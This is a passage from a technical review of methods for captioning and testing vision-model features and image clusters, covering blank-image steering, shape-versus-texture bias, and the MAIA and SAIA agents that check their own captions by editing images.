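The hybrid was better than the five images alone on all four scores, with either kind of highlighting. The blank image alone did about as well as the others on overlap but clearly worse on AUROC. InternVL3, another vision-language model, showed the same ranking with heatmaps. Its AUROC was 0.655 for the blank image, 0.775 for the five images and 0.833 for the hybrid. A later layer of Gemma 3's encoder gave 0.773, 0.857 and 0.908, respectively.

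The last row of the table comes from a control on 1,000 features. Adding a random direction of the same length produced captions that were useless for predicting the feature, so the successful captions depend on the feature's own direction. Overlap and the CLIP score are weak measures, because a caption unrelated to the feature still gets 0.149 for overlap and 0.179 from CLIP in this control, not far below the best methods.

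Even when nothing was added to the blank image, the largest version of Gemma 3, which wrote the captions in the table, described it as a stylised bird in flight. Two smaller versions correctly described a white space. If a feature has little effect on the language model, its caption may be invented in the same way. The random-direction control makes it unlikely that invented captions explain the overall result, but any single caption could still be invented. Comparing methods provides a partial check, because captions based on the five images tended to score better when they were similar to the blank-image caption for the same feature.

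### Animals in place of backgrounds

The main advantage of the blank-image method is that it leaves no surrounding objects to mention. For one feature, the five images led to the caption "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." The blank image led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with dark berries, and the hybrid led to "Flowering tree branch."

Ferrando and colleagues looked for more cases of contextual bias among the 300 features where the two methods' overlap scores differed most. They used Gemma 3 to sort the captions into backgrounds, animals and everything else, then counted the features that the blank-image method had described as background and another method had described as an animal.

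With heatmaps, captions based on the five images wrongly described 125 of the 300 background features as animals. Covering the inactive regions reduced this to 23. The hybrid made the same error for 116 features with heatmaps and 12 with the regions covered. The numbers for InternVL3 were nearly identical, at 125 and 19 for the five images and 117 and 13 for the hybrid.

The researchers chose these features because the methods disagreed on them, so the numbers are not general error rates. The blank-image method scores zero by definition, since the count includes only features it called background. High overlap scores give some reason to trust its background labels for these features, but nobody independently checked what each feature responds to.

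Covering the inactive regions clearly helps more than the hybrid does. Yet the captions written from heatmaps had a higher AUROC (0.791 against 0.723), even though far more of them named animals. The AUROC may not detect this error. If a feature responds to branches and its caption is "bird on a branch", the image generator will draw branches too, and the pictures will activate the feature. A better test would also generate birds without branches and branches without birds.

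### Steering and low-level features

Ferrando and colleagues report that the blank image helps find low-level features. For each feature, they ranked the three captions on all four scores and kept the best, then discarded features whose best caption scored poorly. This left about 5,000 of the 7,690 features that were ever active. Grouping the remaining captions by meaning gave 30 topics. Some were low-level, such as "Repeating patterns/textures" and "Surface texture/patterns", and the blank-image method supplied captions at this level.

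It also found features that seem to represent depth and perspective, which earlier work had considered unique to DINOv2. The depth feature's caption begins "Blurred, out-of-focus background", so the method can at least describe blur.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the level of each feature was judged from its caption. A caption that wrongly described an object feature as a texture would count as a success on a low-level feature. The procedure could cause such errors because it adds the same direction at all 4,096 positions, and a repeated object part may look like a pattern. Ferrando and colleagues didn't score texture or blur captions separately, and they call the depth and perspective examples anecdotal.

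Turning the altered representation back into a picture can also show what a feature does. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP vectors of 1.4 million images. To test a feature, Daujotas raised its strength in the vector of a standard picture and had an image generator draw the result. A reviewer judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen features clearly showed the intended change. Gemini then wrote captions using both the altered picture and images that strongly activated the feature, and the reviewer rated 63% of the captions in another sample of 200 as good or great.

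Many of the most active features were low-level ones for image borders, compression artefacts or small differences in light and shadow. When Daujotas amplified features for fine compression artefacts, the picture barely changed. The image generator may be unable to draw such details, in which case an unchanged picture is weak evidence about what the feature represents.

Both methods also test what a feature causes later in a system, whereas a cluster caption has to explain which images belong in the cluster. The two usually match, but a feature might respond to grainy photographs and lead the language model to talk about old newspapers. "Old newspapers" would then describe the feature's effect correctly but explain poorly which images activate it.

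### Cats with elephant skin

Editing an image directly tests how a network responds to its input. In a well-known early example, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet labels, classified the picture as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%, followed by a lemur (26.4%) and a black swan (9.6%). People who saw images of this kind mostly classified them by shape.

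The usual summary of such tests is the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of images the model assigns to the shape's category, and N_texture is the number it assigns to the texture's. Suppose a model assigns 150 of 1,000 images to the shape's category, 450 to the texture's and 400 to other categories. Its shape bias is 150/(150 + 450), or 25%. The other 400 images don't affect the score.

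According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), a standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture in 70 to 80% of trials. Geirhos and colleagues got the same kind of network to rely on shape by training it on a version of ImageNet with randomised surface styles, where texture no longer helped to identify the object.

Later work has questioned what the test measures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that style transfer also carries over colour and pieces of outline from the texture picture. In one image made from a boat and a chair, the "texture" includes recognisable parts of chairs. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows more images with this problem. The texture also fills the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. When *Visual Anagrams* removed the texture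 from the background, the shape bias of ordinary networks rose by as much as training on stylised images had raised it on the original test. The score therefore depends partly on how much of each picture the texture covers.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that the test shows which property determines a model's answer when shape and texture conflict, not how much the model normally relies on each. A network may classify the image by its elephant skin and still represent the cat's shape in earlier layers. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture agree, and both may help determine an image's cluster.

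*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* recommends weakening one property of an image at a time, which is more useful for testing captions than replacing one property with another. If smoothing the fur in photographs of dogs moves most of them out of a cluster and distorting the dogs' outlines does not, the caption should mention fur. The result of giving the dogs elephant skin would be harder to interpret, because the images would lose one texture and gain another.

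### Systems that edit images to check their own captions

Planning such edits by hand for thousands of groups would take too long. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, which automates the work for single features. MAIA gives a vision-language model the 15 images that activate a feature most, along with tools to generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the feature's response. The model proposes a caption, writes a short program to test it and revises it based on the results. For a feature that seems to respond to bow ties, the model might compare a bow tie on a child with one on a pet, then replace the bow tie with a plain shirt.

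Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 artificial features whose correct descriptions they knew, including one for stripes. People preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, which uses only the most strongly activating images, in 73% of comparisons, and to those written by human experts with the same tools in 53%.

For features in real networks, the researchers generated images that should activate a feature according to its caption, as well as neutral images. The table shows how much more strongly the caption-based images activated features of ResNet-152 than the neutral ones did. The values are differences between the reported averages and are comparable only within a row.

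| Part of the network | Features | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 10 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Block 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Block 2 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Block 3 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| Block 4 | 30 | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |

MAIA was clearly better than MILAN only in the last block, where features tend to respond to objects. In the earlier blocks, where colours and simple patterns are more common, experiments with edited images barely helped. The human experts also failed in blocks 1 and 2, though they described only a quarter of the features.

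The test itself may be part of the problem, because the neutral images show things such as a red bus or a field of flowers, which also contain edges, colours and repeated patterns. Even a perfect caption for a feature that responds to diagonal lines might therefore produce only a small difference. Testing a low-level caption requires neutral images without the named property, and random everyday scenes usually contain it.

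Editing tools cause errors. The ones MAIA used sometimes failed to make the requested edit, especially when asked to remove something, so Rott Shaham and colleagues told MAIA to request replacements instead. MAIA also tended to look for confirmation of its first idea and to draw conclusions from too few images.

A larger test with people suggests that experiments don't necessarily produce better captions. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people mark which images fit a caption and correlated their answers with the feature's activation across all kinds of images, not only those that activated it most. MAIA's average correlation was 0.12, while a much simpler method that uses the full range of activations to pick one concept from a fixed list reached 0.19. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that MAIA's captions were often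 too specific because it started from the images that activated the feature most, and that the captions varied a lot in quality. The study covered 200 features from late layers, so it doesn't settle which method is better for colours and textures.

### When the system rejects its own caption

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes SAIA, a successor to MAIA that adds a test of its explanation. Once SAIA has settled on an explanation, a separate language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should get a high score from the model under study and ten that should get a low one. Both sets show the same kind of object, but only the first has the property in the explanation. If the scores don't differ enough, SAIA starts another round of experiments, using the failed pictures as evidence. Most runs end after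 two to four rounds.

This comparison avoids the main weakness of random neutral images. If the explanation is "red buses", the low-scoring set contains buses of other colours, so the broader explanation "buses" cannot pass.

Li and colleagues built 130 object recognisers that each depend on a known property. A recogniser for red buses, for example, gives a lower score to buses of any other colour. Their full list has 25 recognisers that depend on an object's colour and six that depend on whether it is made of wood or ceramic. The others depend on the setting, the state of the object, or the age or gender of a person in the picture.

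SAIA's explanations predicted the recognisers' scores better than those of MAIA and MILAN, and its own test scores rose over successive rounds for colour and the other properties. When GPT-4 compared the explanations with the correct answers, it chose SAIA's only around 60% of the time. None of the recognisers depends on blur, lighting or an abstract texture, although SAIA's instructions list lighting and image quality among the things to check. The benchmark uses SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, to detect colours and materials, so it can include only properties that SigLIP recognises.

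Ten further recognisers depend on two properties each. Five require both, as with a bench that must be wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both properties for four of them. The other five require only one of the two, and SAIA identified both properties for only one of them. MAIA never identified both. For a recogniser that accepts benches that are wooden or on a beach, SAIA concluded that it responds most strongly to traditional park benches in natural settings. Park benches are often wooden, so this explanation fits many of the images the recogniser accepts.

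Image generators can also restore the correlation that an experiment is meant to break. When Li and colleagues studied a tie recogniser that responds more strongly to men, the generator almost always drew a man for the prompt "a person wearing a tie". SAIA still found the right answer but needed more rounds. Similarly, a generator prompted for a zebra without stripes may still draw the stripes.

Results on generated pictures can also look stronger than results on photographs. SAIA found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms. On generated pictures, CLIP's average score was 0.22 with a classroom and 0.17 without one. On real photographs, the scores were 0.25 and 0.23, a difference less than half as large.

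*AnyBottle* (2026) labels sparse autoencoder features using a version of MAIA that runs up to 25 rounds of experiments, generating or editing a few pictures at a time.

### Applying the tests to a whole cluster

A cluster is easy to test in the same way, at least in principle. SAIA works with any model that gives an image a score, and for a cluster with centre c the score could be

s(x) = −|f(x) − c|²

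This value rises as an image's vector approaches the centre. A program can compute it for an edited image in one pass through the network, without rerunning k-means.

Suppose a researcher takes 100 photographs from the zebra cluster, edits each one in four ways and counts how many the model still assigns to the cluster. The results might look like this:

| Edit | Still in the cluster |
|---|---|
| Repaint part of the background (control) | 94 |
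| Turn the picture grey | 91 |
| Paint over the stripes | 15 |
| Replace the zebra with a striped sofa | 82 |

These made-up results would support "bold black and white stripes" over "zebras". The control matters because the algorithm may have split similar zebras into two clusters (over-fragmentation), in which case even a tiny change can push a picture across the boundary. The researcher should also record how far each edit moves the picture's vector away from the cluster's centre.

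Some low-level properties are easier to edit than objects. A simple program can blur a picture, change its colours or lower its contrast by an exact amount, without the risk of an image generator making the wrong edit. The changes need to be large enough, however. MoCo is trained to match views whose colours differ slightly, so a small shift in colour should hardly move a vector, even in a cluster of brown dogs. Replacing a tennis ball's felt with plastic while keeping its shape is harder and requires a generator.

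The blank-image method is harder to transfer because it needs a language model that can read the encoder's output, and neither MoCo nor SeLa has one. For clusters made from Gemma 3's own encoder, a researcher could try adding the difference between the cluster's average vector and the average vector of all images. But Ferrando and colleagues tested only directions from a sparse autoencoder, which should each represent one property. A cluster's average may combine an animal, a background and a colour, and the language model might mention only one of them.

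In the closest experiment on whole clusters, Lowe and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds, which disrupted some models' clusters much more than others'. However, they clustered the altered images from scratch and compared the result with object categories, so they did not test whether a caption was right about a particular cluster. The intervention studies on single features did test captions, but their firmest results concern objects, settings and plain colours. We don't yet know whether the same methods can reliably identify a cluster formed by texture or blur. SAIA had trouble with recognisers that accept either of two properties, which suggests that mixed clusters will be even harder to identify.
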